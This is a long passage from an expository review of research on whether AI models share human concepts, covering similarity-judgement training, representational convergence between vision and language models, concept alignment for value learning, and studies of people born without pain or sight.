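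In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed this into a way of retraining whole models. They first adjusted a large vision model to fit the THINGS choices, including how uncertain people were. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of human choices, against a ceiling of 66.7%. They then used it to generate similarity judgements for many more photographs, from ImageNet, and trained other vision models to reproduce them. This turned a limited set of human choices into a much larger training set.

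To test the results, they collected new human judgements at three levels of abstraction. Some triplets contained very different things, some contained things from one category, and others tested the boundaries between categories.

| Type of triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
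| Category boundaries | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Training helped most with comparisons between very different things, where the models had been weakest. Before training, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards closer to other animals. Mahner and colleagues' findings suggest that these models need this kind of change.

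The trained models could choose the correct answer more often than people agreed with each other, because the correct answer was whatever most participants chose. Training also made the models uncertain about more of the triplets that people were uncertain about. For triplets of very different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5.

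Training on similarity judgements predictably improves similarity judgements, so its effects on other tasks are more interesting. When models had to classify photographs after seeing one labelled example of each category, the training improved performance in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. The models also performed better when the test photographs showed different subgroups of a category from those in training. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because image models misclassify them.

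Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had learned from several kinds of input from the start. On the three types of triplet, they did about as well as the better vision models before the extra training, or slightly better, but far worse than the retrained models. For this task, training on human judgements helped more than Gemini's much wider range of input. But Gemini had no special training for the task, and a version trained on the same judgements might have done as well as the retrained models or better.

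### Teaching multimodal models the reasons too

E and colleagues tried something similar with vision-language models, adding reasons to the choices. For each triplet, they removed the 66 human dimensions one at a time to find which mattered most, as with milk and wine. They then had a language model write an explanation based on that dimension. They trained Qwen3-VL models to produce the explanation followed by the human choice, mixing in ordinary image tasks so the models wouldn't lose their other skills.

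| Qwen3-VL model | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion parameters | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

All three models remained well below the human ceiling of 68.7% on this test. Compared with reasoning first, training on human judgements added 4.7 percentage points for the middle model but only 0.8 for the largest. Letting the models reason had a much bigger effect than this training. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the largest model's better starting point, but that doesn't explain why it remained so far below the ceiling.

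The results on other tasks were also mixed. Scores on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images in many academic subjects, rose by three to four points. Scores on MMBench, a broader test of understanding images, fell slightly for two of the models and by 3.6 points for the largest.

Telling a model which features to consider doesn't seem to be a good substitute for training. Du and colleagues gave an example in which ChatGPT-3.5 made the same choice as people once it was told to focus on red. But when E and colleagues told the smallest Qwen3-VL model which dimension had mattered most for each triplet, its agreement with people fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. An instruction to consider colour doesn't specify which two of three objects people will consider closest in colour, or how to weigh colour against everything else.

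The explanations may not have been what helped, either. Comparing trained models with untrained ones doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the choices. A language model, rather than people, wrote the explanations from a statistical guess about what mattered, and E and colleagues acknowledge that some contain factual errors. A model could learn to say that it paired milk with wine because both are drinks, even if that isn't why it or anyone else made the choice.

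Training on human judgements therefore seems to be a more direct way to make a model compare objects as people do than adding sensory input, at least for image models. The case is weaker for large vision-language models, which gained less. Du and colleagues note that the THINGS participants were mostly English speakers comfortable with technology. A model trained on their choices learns what that group tends to find similar, and may be a poor match for people who would sort the same photographs differently.

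## Vision models and text models trained separately

A vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text share no sensory input. If they still represent the world in similar ways, something other than shared input must explain the similarity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that such models already have similar representations and that the similarity will grow as models improve.

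### Different shadows of the same world

Huh and colleagues expect models trained on images and models trained on text to converge on a representation of the world behind the data, or at least of its statistics, meaning which things tend to occur together. They compare images and text to different shadows of one world, as in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. The natural abstraction hypothesis similarly predicts that very different learners will find the same high-level concepts useful.

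Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that models now have to do many tasks. Many representations would let a model tell grass from sky, which it can do by colour alone, but far fewer would also let it recognise swans and judge distances. The second is that a larger model is more likely to be able to find the best representation, if there is one. The third is that neural networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models, which would stop two large models from fitting the same data in different, needlessly complicated ways.

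They also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Under certain assumptions, it does best by making the similarity of two things equal to the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant. If swans appear in 10% of scenes and lakes in 20%, they would appear together in 2% by chance. If they appear together in 6%, their similarity is ln 3, or about 1.1, plus the constant. Suppose also that each thing always produces one particular image and one particular word. The images of swans and lakes then occur together exactly as often as the words do, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

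Real images and words don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that language may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that when two kinds of input carry different information, models will converge only as far as the information overlaps. Images and text seem to share a lot of information about colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours so that those found near each other in photographs were close together, and the result roughly matched both the arrangement that language models learn from text and the one that people perceive.

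### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare a vision model with a language model using captioned images. For each image, they find the *k* other images that the vision model represents most similarly, and the *k* other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that image's caption. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all image-caption pairs.

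For example, suppose *k* is 3. The vision model's nearest neighbours for a picture of a swan are pictures of a goose, a duck and a sailing boat. The language model's nearest neighbours for the caption are the captions of the goose, the duck and a ballet dancer. The models share two of three neighbours, so the score for the swan is about 0.67. Two models with unrelated representations would score about *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of items.

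Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text generally matched the vision models more closely. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than the weaker ones.

However, the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16. With *k* = 10, this means the models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average, though chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 was mostly noise or reflected major differences.

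### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether this agreement extends to details. They used a vision model, DINOv2, and a text-only model, OpenLLaMA, to find each item's neighbours in much larger sets of captioned images.

| Number of items to search | Score with *k* = 10 | Average number of shared neighbours out of ten |
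|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 1.35 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The models shared about 1.4 of every ten neighbours in the small set and about one neighbour for every 12 or 13 items compared in the large one.

The larger set is a harder test because it is denser. A varied set of 1,024 images may contain only a few birds, so both models will probably place them among a swan's nearest neighbours, even if the models represent different details. A set of 15 million may contain thousands of swans. The vision model's nearest neighbours might then be swans in the same pose, while the language model's are captions that mention the same species. The models will share neighbours only if they also represent the same swans as most alike.

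The score stayed about the same when the researchers increased *k* along with the size of the set. If *k* is always 1% of the set, it is about 10 for 1,024 items and 150,000 for 15 million. A swan's nearest 150,000 neighbours could include birds of all kinds, so this test is no finer than the original one.

In the same large sets, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so dense sets don't always produce low scores. The score of 0.008 is far above chance, which would be less than one in a million, so the two kinds of model have learned related things. But if they had converged on the same representation, they would agree however dense the set was.

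One objection is that captions leave things out, so a language model can't group swans by pose if the captions don't mention it. Koepke and colleagues therefore had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Longer captions increased agreement between the vision and language models, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. When the researchers correlated whole similarity matrices, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. It reached 83% to 92% on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which depends mostly on the broadest differences between items.

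Koepke and colleagues also reduced each model's representations to the few patterns that account for most of the variation. With only three patterns, the similarity matrices of the vision and language models correlated at 0.75. Adding the remaining patterns lowered the correlation to 0.55, though it didn't lower the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

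One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within a single ImageNet category, agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher percentage than across the whole set. Language models with long captions therefore seem to share some, though not all, fine structure with vision models.

Models can therefore learn many of the same broad categories from very different input, just as people born blind learn which animals are birds. But the type of input seems to matter a good deal for finer comparisons. Its effect may be somewhat smaller than the scores suggest, since two language models often also have similar designs and overlapping training data.

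Learning to act can also produce similar broad groupings, according to *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026). Milano and Nolfi trained a simulated agent to carry out 108 commands, such as "go to the red ball". The agent learned its representations of the commands only by imitating the right actions, and they resembled those of several text-only models. But the comparison considered each command's 15 nearest neighbours out of the 108 commands, which is even coarser than the nearest 1%. The commands also all combined a few actions, colours and objects, so almost any system that distinguished these would group the commands in similar ways.

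### Are better language models still getting closer?

The hypothesis predicts that language models will become more like vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, many of them newer. When they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models' match with DINOv2 levelled off. The upward trend partly continued when they used older tests of text prediction and common sense.

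In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia captions are partly to blame because they are short and noisy. They compared 21 language models with a newer vision model, DINOv3, using several sets of captions. For each set, they correlated the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, with how well the models matched DINOv3.

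| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and match with DINOv3 |
|---|---|
| Short, written by a model | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The detailed captions, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend therefore persists for newer models if the captions describe the images well, even briefly. It also depends on the ability being tested. With the detailed captions, the match correlated at 0.73 with scores on a science test but not significantly with scores on a test of mathematical reasoning. This makes sense if a language model becomes more like a vision model by learning about the world, because solving equations doesn't require knowledge of things like swans.

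These results are compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main finding. Herbst and colleagues used *k* = 10 with 1,024 items, so they showed that better language models agree more with vision models about broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at 10 but searched a million items, the advantage of better language models disappeared. But that test used Wikipedia captions, and nobody has repeated it with a million captions as good as the detailed ones.

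Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. CLIP scored lower than the separately trained models, even though its developers trained it to give images and their captions similar representations. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model that takes both images and text, scored higher. Training on images and text together is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the level of agreement that the separately trained models reached.

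### When similarity comes from the measure

Some measures make large models look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which raises the scores that many measures give to unrelated representations. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, then report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons, some of which will score high by chance.

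To solve this, they shuffle the captions among the images and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores arise without a real relationship. If 95% of the shuffled scores are at or below a threshold *t*, a real score *s* becomes (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*. For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

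This correction greatly weakened the evidence from measures of overall structure. The correlation between language models' ability and their CKA scores with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are or on their overall arrangement.

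This seems to contradict Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that models share broad categories but not details, though the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a neighbour. Gröger and colleagues also counted the 10 nearest items out of 1,024 as an item's neighbours (*k* = 10), which is the nearest 1% of a sparse set. Koepke and colleagues argue that agreement about these neighbours reflects agreement about broad categories.

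Shuffling doesn't remove every misleading source of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models with untrained versions, whose internal numbers were still random. The untrained models had an average CKA score of 0.864 with each other, and the trained ones 0.612. The untrained models also scored higher on a count of shared neighbours, so the number of dimensions probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Untrained models of similar design process the same words in similar ways, and training makes them more different.

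High similarity between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same things about the world. The result is less of a problem for comparing a vision model with a language model, because one processes images and the other processes text, though Usama and Chang did not test any vision models.

They also found that language models' representations were more alike on problems most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics. Models can therefore have similar representations without understanding the problem.

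### Making a model see an elephant

Similar representations could still affect what models do in different ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, another paper from November, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether a change that pushes one model towards a word has the same effect in another. For each word, they calculated the change to a model's internal numbers that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They call the full set of these changes, or directions, the model's J-space.

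They then looked for a single rotation that would line up a language model's directions with those in the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so if "swan" points in nearly the same direction as "goose" before the rotation, it still does afterwards. A rotation can therefore line up the two models' directions only if both models arrange the words in much the same way. The researchers fitted the rotation using 1,446 words and tested it on words they had left out.

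In one test, researchers showed Qwen3-VL two photographs of dogs side by side. They subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant" in Llama, a text-only model, then rotated the result and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of the left half. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. They repeated the test with other objects and with directions from four language models, three of them text-only. Qwen3-VL named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time, and almost never did so without the change.

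When the researchers asked about the object's visual attributes, the model's answers changed to suit the new object on 74% of questions, so it wasn't just repeating a word. Changing the old object to the new one worked much less often when the image was plain grey or showed something unrelated, so the effect depended partly on what was in the picture.

But Qwen3-VL had learned from text as well as images, including images paired with text. Its success shows that text-only models arrange words in a way that fits how Qwen3-VL connects images with words, but not that vision alone would lead to the same arrangement. Much simpler word representations, based on which words occur together, worked 51% of the time on whole images, compared with 87% for the language models' directions.

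Murphy and Brostow therefore ran a stricter test with 19 image classifiers that had never trained on text. Adding a language model's rotated direction for a category made a classifier's odds of choosing that category about 20 times higher. Measured in log odds, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction for the category. In the reverse test, a classifier's direction had 20% of the effect of the language model's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also applied to closely related categories. Adding the direction for one breed of dog, for example, would mostly push a classifier towards dogs in general, which fits the finding that the two kinds of model share broad categories more than details.

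The classifiers also had indirect help from people, because they had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without category labels, did worse on this test than networks with randomised layers. Murphy and Brostow suggest that a model's directions will match only if it has been trained to produce meaningful outputs. Another possibility is that the human categories created much of the match, since models with no sensory input in common can still depend on the same human decisions about what to name and how to sort it.

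DINOv2 learned without labels but shares some neighbours with text-only models, so labels can't explain all the agreement. People still influence what a vision model learns by choosing what to photograph, and they probably often photograph the same things they write about.

### Telling a text-only model to "see"

A text-only model can also become more like a vision model without further training. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. The researchers then averaged each model's representations over the text it wrote in response.

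Asking the largest model to imagine seeing the scene in a caption made its representations more like DINOv2's and less like those of a model trained on sounds. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect. One caption was about *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice in an omelette. When the model wasn't asked to imagine seeing or hearing it, it wrote mostly about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included captions about a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to imagine seeing it, the model described the omelette and possible toppings, and the nearest neighbours were about other foods.

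The improvement seems to come from accurate description. The match with the vision model got worse when Wang and colleagues removed sensory words from the generated text, and also when they added random visual words to the captions. The request did not improve the model's representation of the caption itself, before the model had written anything. It also failed when the model couldn't identify what a caption referred to. When asked to picture the flag of a place with a garbled name, the model wrote guesses about the spelling, and its neighbours became less like the vision model's.

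The model therefore had information about how things look that it didn't use until prompted, much like the models that could rate a word as emotional but rarely mentioned emotion unprompted. The closer match doesn't mean that its concept of fried rice changed, since we would expect a longer text that says more about appearance to match images better. Still, the model had learned enough from text to add details that fit the picture. When it answered questions about images from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score slightly, from 64.8 to 67.1.

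### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with people

Nearly all this evidence comes from comparing models with other models, so it is little help in judging whether they share people's concepts. In the earlier example of sorting four animals, two models that sort by colour agree perfectly, but each has a correlation of −0.5 with a person who sorts by kind. If a third model switched from sorting by kind to sorting by colour, the models would have converged, but the third would agree less with that person than before.

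In practice, models may become more like one another without becoming more like people. More capable vision models are more alike, but *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a vision model's size and design hardly affected how well it matched people's choices. Language models' lists of properties also resembled one another much more than they resembled people's lists.

The hypothesis could still be true if people and models are approaching the same representation of reality at different speeds. But people need concepts that help them find food, avoid danger and talk to each other, not a complete statistical model of the world, and speakers of different languages meet these needs with different categories. A model could represent the world more accurately than people do and therefore draw some distinctions differently.

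Even a close match between a model's representations and a person's wouldn't settle what the model's representations are about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes occur by mistake, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and never be mistaken. Its correlations with the world don't show which is right. If two systems respond to the same dogs and badly lit horses, their similarity matrices will match on either interpretation.

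Landau and Keren favour judging what a state is about by how the rest of the system uses it. If the state leads a robot to throw a ball and expect it back, the state is more plausibly about dogs, and its response to the horse is an error. On this view, changing a model's internal state and watching what the model does, as Murphy and Brostow did, gives better evidence of shared content than a similarity score. It still doesn't show that the model would use the concept as a person would in other situations.

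### What brain comparisons add

Brain scans allow a more direct comparison with people. If models are converging on a representation of reality that the brain also uses, larger and more capable models should match brain activity better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) checks this prediction against 25 recent brain-imaging studies. In most of them, researchers gave people and a model the same material, such as a story, and fitted a formula to predict each person's brain activity from the model's representations. They then tested the formula by correlating its predictions with the real activity.

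Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But a larger model also gives the formula more numbers, which could improve its predictions even if the model had learned nothing more. When one team controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another team found that models trained on a human-scale 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

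López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the prediction, although neither size nor skill at predicting text fully explains the match. That conclusion seems generous to the hypothesis, which implies that models should keep getting closer to the brain as they learn more. If 100 million words are nearly enough, most of what larger models learn beyond that brings them little closer, at least by this measure.

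A match with brain activity during reading could reflect how people process language rather than what they know about the things described. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*. They used brain scans of 17 people who had encountered 180 concepts, such as "bird", in three forms: in a sentence, among related words, and with a picture. The researchers looked for parts of the brain that responded to a concept similarly in all three forms. To measure this, they correlated each part's responses to the 180 concepts between each pair of forms, then averaged the three correlations.

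They then tested 15 models, some text-only and some vision-language. Both kinds predicted activity better in brain areas that responded more consistently across the three forms, even where the response to language was weak. This suggests that text-only models capture something about concepts that isn't specific to language. However, each picture appeared with the concept's name, and participants had to think about what the word meant. Because all three forms included the word, the study doesn't show that these areas would respond in the same way to the picture alone.

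Matching brain activity is also different from making the same judgements, as the comparison of blind and sighted people showed. With models, the formula can also give extra weight to whichever features best predict brain activity. A model might represent both the colour of a swan and the fact that it is a bird, and the formula could rely almost entirely on the second. The model would then predict brain activity well, but might still group the swan with the polar bear when asked which animals were most alike.

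## Specifying values to a system whose concepts may differ

If a system's concepts differ from a person's, the two can interpret the same instruction differently. An AI system told to avoid harm has to decide whether a vaccination harms a child, whether honest criticism harms an employee and whether anyone can harm an insect. Two systems could give equal priority to avoiding harm and still behave very differently because they count different things as harm.

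Value alignment is the task of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) review 172 papers on the subject and note that guidelines for AI too often describe values vaguely, which leaves developers to interpret them, perhaps inconsistently.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align their values. They give the example of young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and think the tall glass contains more. A child and an adult who saw the same thing could therefore both want to share some juice fairly but disagree about what a fair share is.

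In another of their examples, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her several seconds before the crash, but its software made no allowance for people crossing there, and better cameras would not have supplied that missing concept.

The claim that concepts must come first seems too strong, though. An adult can teach a child to share juice by correcting mistakes, and the child may learn about volume and fairness together. Rane and colleagues themselves stress that people refine their concepts by talking to each other. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a system can't reliably follow an instruction if it misunderstands the concepts in it, even if its goal is to comply.

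Even a system with human concepts would need to know whose concepts an instruction uses, since concepts vary between languages and individuals. For example, an operator might tell a system to let people onto a ski slope only if they know how to ski. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey about someone who has studied skiing in books and videos but never tried it. Asked in their own language, 68% of Japanese speakers said this person knew how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers.

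### Learning what someone wants by watching them

People could let a system infer their values from behaviour instead of describing them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches someone act and works out which goals would best explain the actions. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this goes wrong if the learner assumes that the person represents the situation the same way it does. Someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. A learner that assumes they do know might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

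In the standard method, a reward function *R* gives the value to the person of taking each action in each situation. A transition function *T* gives the chance that an action will lead to each possible next situation. The learner observes a sequence of situations and actions, *ζ*, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each reward function is:

*P*(*R*|*ζ*) = *P*(*ζ*|*R*) × *P*(*R*) / *P*(*ζ*)

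To find *P*(*ζ*|*R*), the learner multiplies the chances that someone with those goals would take each observed action. This method allows for occasional poor choices but assumes that the person plans using the true *T*.

Rane and colleagues replace *T* with the person's own simplified version of it, *T̃*, which they call a construal. The learner now infers the goals and the construal together:

*P*(*R*, *T̃*|*ζ*) = *P*(*ζ*|*R*, *T̃*) × *P*(*R*, *T̃*) / *P*(*ζ*)

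For example, suppose a woman takes the long route home. She either dislikes the shortcut or is indifferent to it, and she either has it in mind or doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely. The probability that she takes the long route is 0.1 if she is indifferent to the shortcut and has it in mind, and 0.9 otherwise.

| Her attitude to the shortcut | Has it in mind | Chance beforehand | Chance of taking the long route | Product |
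|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Dislikes it | No | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Indifferent | Yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Indifferent | No | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

A learner that assumes she has the shortcut in mind uses only the two "yes" rows. It calculates the probability that she dislikes the shortcut as 0.225/(0.225 + 0.025), or 0.90. A learner that also infers whether she has it in mind uses all four rows and gets 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64.

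Watching her for longer doesn't necessarily help. If she takes the long route again with the same attitude and the same things in mind, the first learner's estimate rises to 0.99, but the second's rises only to 0.66. The second learner's estimate can't rise above two-thirds however often she takes that route, because she may never have noticed the shortcut.

Telling her about the shortcut is much more informative. If she takes the long route once, hears about the shortcut and then takes the long route again, the probability that she dislikes the shortcut rises to about 0.94. If she takes the shortcut instead, the probability falls to about 0.17. A learner that can ask questions or explain the options may therefore learn more from one conversation than from months of observation.

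### How bad can the mistake be?

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a learner could perform if it ignored construals. The limit is *γ* × *R*ₘₐₓ × *D*/(1 − *γ*)². *R*ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest reward for a single action, and *D* measures the biggest difference between the true transitions and those the person has in mind. The discount rate *γ* is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The limit grows when the person's picture of the world is less accurate, when rewards are larger, or when the distant future matters more.

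The paper calls this limit tight, but it can exceed the largest possible gap when a mistake is large. If someone thinks an open door is locked, *D* is 2. With a discount rate of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180. But total rewards must then lie between −10 and 10, so the gap can't be more than 20. The formula therefore shows what makes a serious mistake possible, but simulations give a better idea of whether one happens.

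In the simulations, people walked through three mazes towards a pink goal or a yellow one. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some had light blue notches that people could walk through. In the most difficult case, a person preferred the pink goal but didn't realise that the notches were passable. This person saw a way to the pink goal in only one maze, so they went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard learner inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow, while the learner that also considered construals correctly inferred pink.

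The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% correctly inferred that the person preferred pink, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% were right. However, the instructions had warned participants that some people might not notice the notches, and the researchers asked about this directly. The experiment shows that people can take a misunderstanding into account, but not that they would think of it without a prompt.

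The learner that did well had a different model of the maze from the person's. In its model, people could walk through the notches, and it succeeded by modeling what someone unaware of this would do. A system may therefore be able to learn our values without having our concepts, if it can represent them. Sharing our senses wouldn't be enough, because everyone in this example saw the same maze but only some noticed the notches.

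The researchers made the learner's job easier by specifying which feature people might overlook. In real life there are countless possibilities, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, and a learner that allows for all of them can explain almost any behaviour by assuming a suitable misunderstanding. A woman who goes to a fast-food restaurant might like it, might not know about the better bakery next door, or might think she is in the bakery. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan, even with a preference for simpler explanations. The learner also needs assumptions about how people typically think.

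### Judging pain without having felt it

In the mazes, the learner had information the person lacked. The reverse may be a bigger problem for learning values, since a system may lack an experience that matters a great deal to people. The closest human case is congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which people are born unable to feel physical pain.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) examines how people with this condition judge the pain of others. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), the 12 patients showed no discomfort at prolonged pinpricks or a temperature of 50°C. They rated the pain of imaginary events, including a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, on a scale from 1 to 10. They also judged pain from people's faces and rated video clips of accidents, such as a woman falling forward on a treadmill.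 The clips didn't include the injured people's faces or the sound of their reactions.

The patients rated the described events much as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. But they gave the accidents in the clips lower ratings on average, disagreed more with each other about them, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

On a questionnaire alone, the patients would have seemed to understand pain as well as anyone. They had presumably heard that dentists' drills hurt, and a grimace shows that someone is in pain. The clips included no description or reaction, so the patients had to work out for themselves how much a fall would hurt, and seeing the accident didn't make up for never having felt pain. An AI system could have a similar weakness, judging harm well when someone describes it or cries out but underestimating it when nobody does.

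Some patients seem to have compensated for this. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings to both the faces and the clips, a pattern not found in the other participants. So some people with the condition could recognise pain in others despite never having felt it. There is also no objective measure of how much the falls hurt, so the lower ratings show that the patients disagreed with other people, not necessarily that they were wrong.

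The comparison with AI is limited because the patients had experienced other kinds of suffering. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition who felt a full range of emotions, including painful ones. Someone who has felt grief or fear knows what it is to want a feeling to stop. We can't assume that an AI system has anything similar. However, a language model has been trained on far more descriptions of accidents than any patient has heard, so it may be more accurate about some of them.

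In a later study, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two areas associated with pain were active in both groups. These areas may respond to anything upsetting or important, so their activity doesn't establish that the patients shared the pain. *The 'pain matrix' may only be peripherally related to pain* (Radiology Business) describes two people unable to feel pain whose brains responded normally to stimuli that others found painful, although they reported feeling none.

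Other scan results suggest that the patients reached their judgements differently. In patients with more empathy, the injury clips produced more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. This wasn't true of the other participants. Their physical arousal rose with activity in the two pain-related areas, which it didn't do in the patients. The patients may therefore have relied on thinking about the other person's feelings where other people partly relied on their own bodies' reactions. If so, two people can have different reasons for agreeing that an injury is painful, and may disagree in unfamiliar cases where those reasons support different answers.

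### Blind people's understanding of other minds

If sharing people's senses were necessary for understanding what matters to them, blind people should have trouble understanding sighted people's feelings. MIT News' *Thinking of you* describes two theories of how people understand other minds. In one, they imagine themselves in the other person's situation. In the other, they use an abstract model of how minds work, much as someone who has never dropped an egg from a tall building can predict that it will break. Blind people can't recall what it is like to see a love letter, so the first theory suggests they should find such experiences harder to understand.

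Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, scanned the brains of congenitally blind and sighted adults while they listened to stories about other people. Both groups used similar brain areas to reason about others' beliefs, including beliefs based on seeing. Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, reanalysed the results for nine blind and 13 sighted participants. In some stories, people learned good or bad news by sight, and in others by hearing, for instance from a friend's worried face or voice. Participants rated how the main character felt, from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good).

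| How the character learned the news | Sighted participants | Blind participants |
|---|---|---|
| Saw something good | 3.65 | 3.43 |
| Heard something good | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| Saw something bad | 1.88 | 1.95 |
| Heard something bad | 1.84 | 1.81 |

There was no significant difference between the blind and sighted groups. In both, part of the area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet also responded in slightly different patterns to stories about learning news by sight and stories about learning it by hearing. Blind people therefore seem to represent seeing as a distinct way of learning something, even though they have never seen.

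The ratings were an easy test, however, because almost anyone can know without sight that people dislike criticism or enjoy winning. Like the questionnaire about pain, the stories stated what happened, so the test may have missed differences that would appear in real encounters. Nine blind participants are also too few to rule out modest differences.

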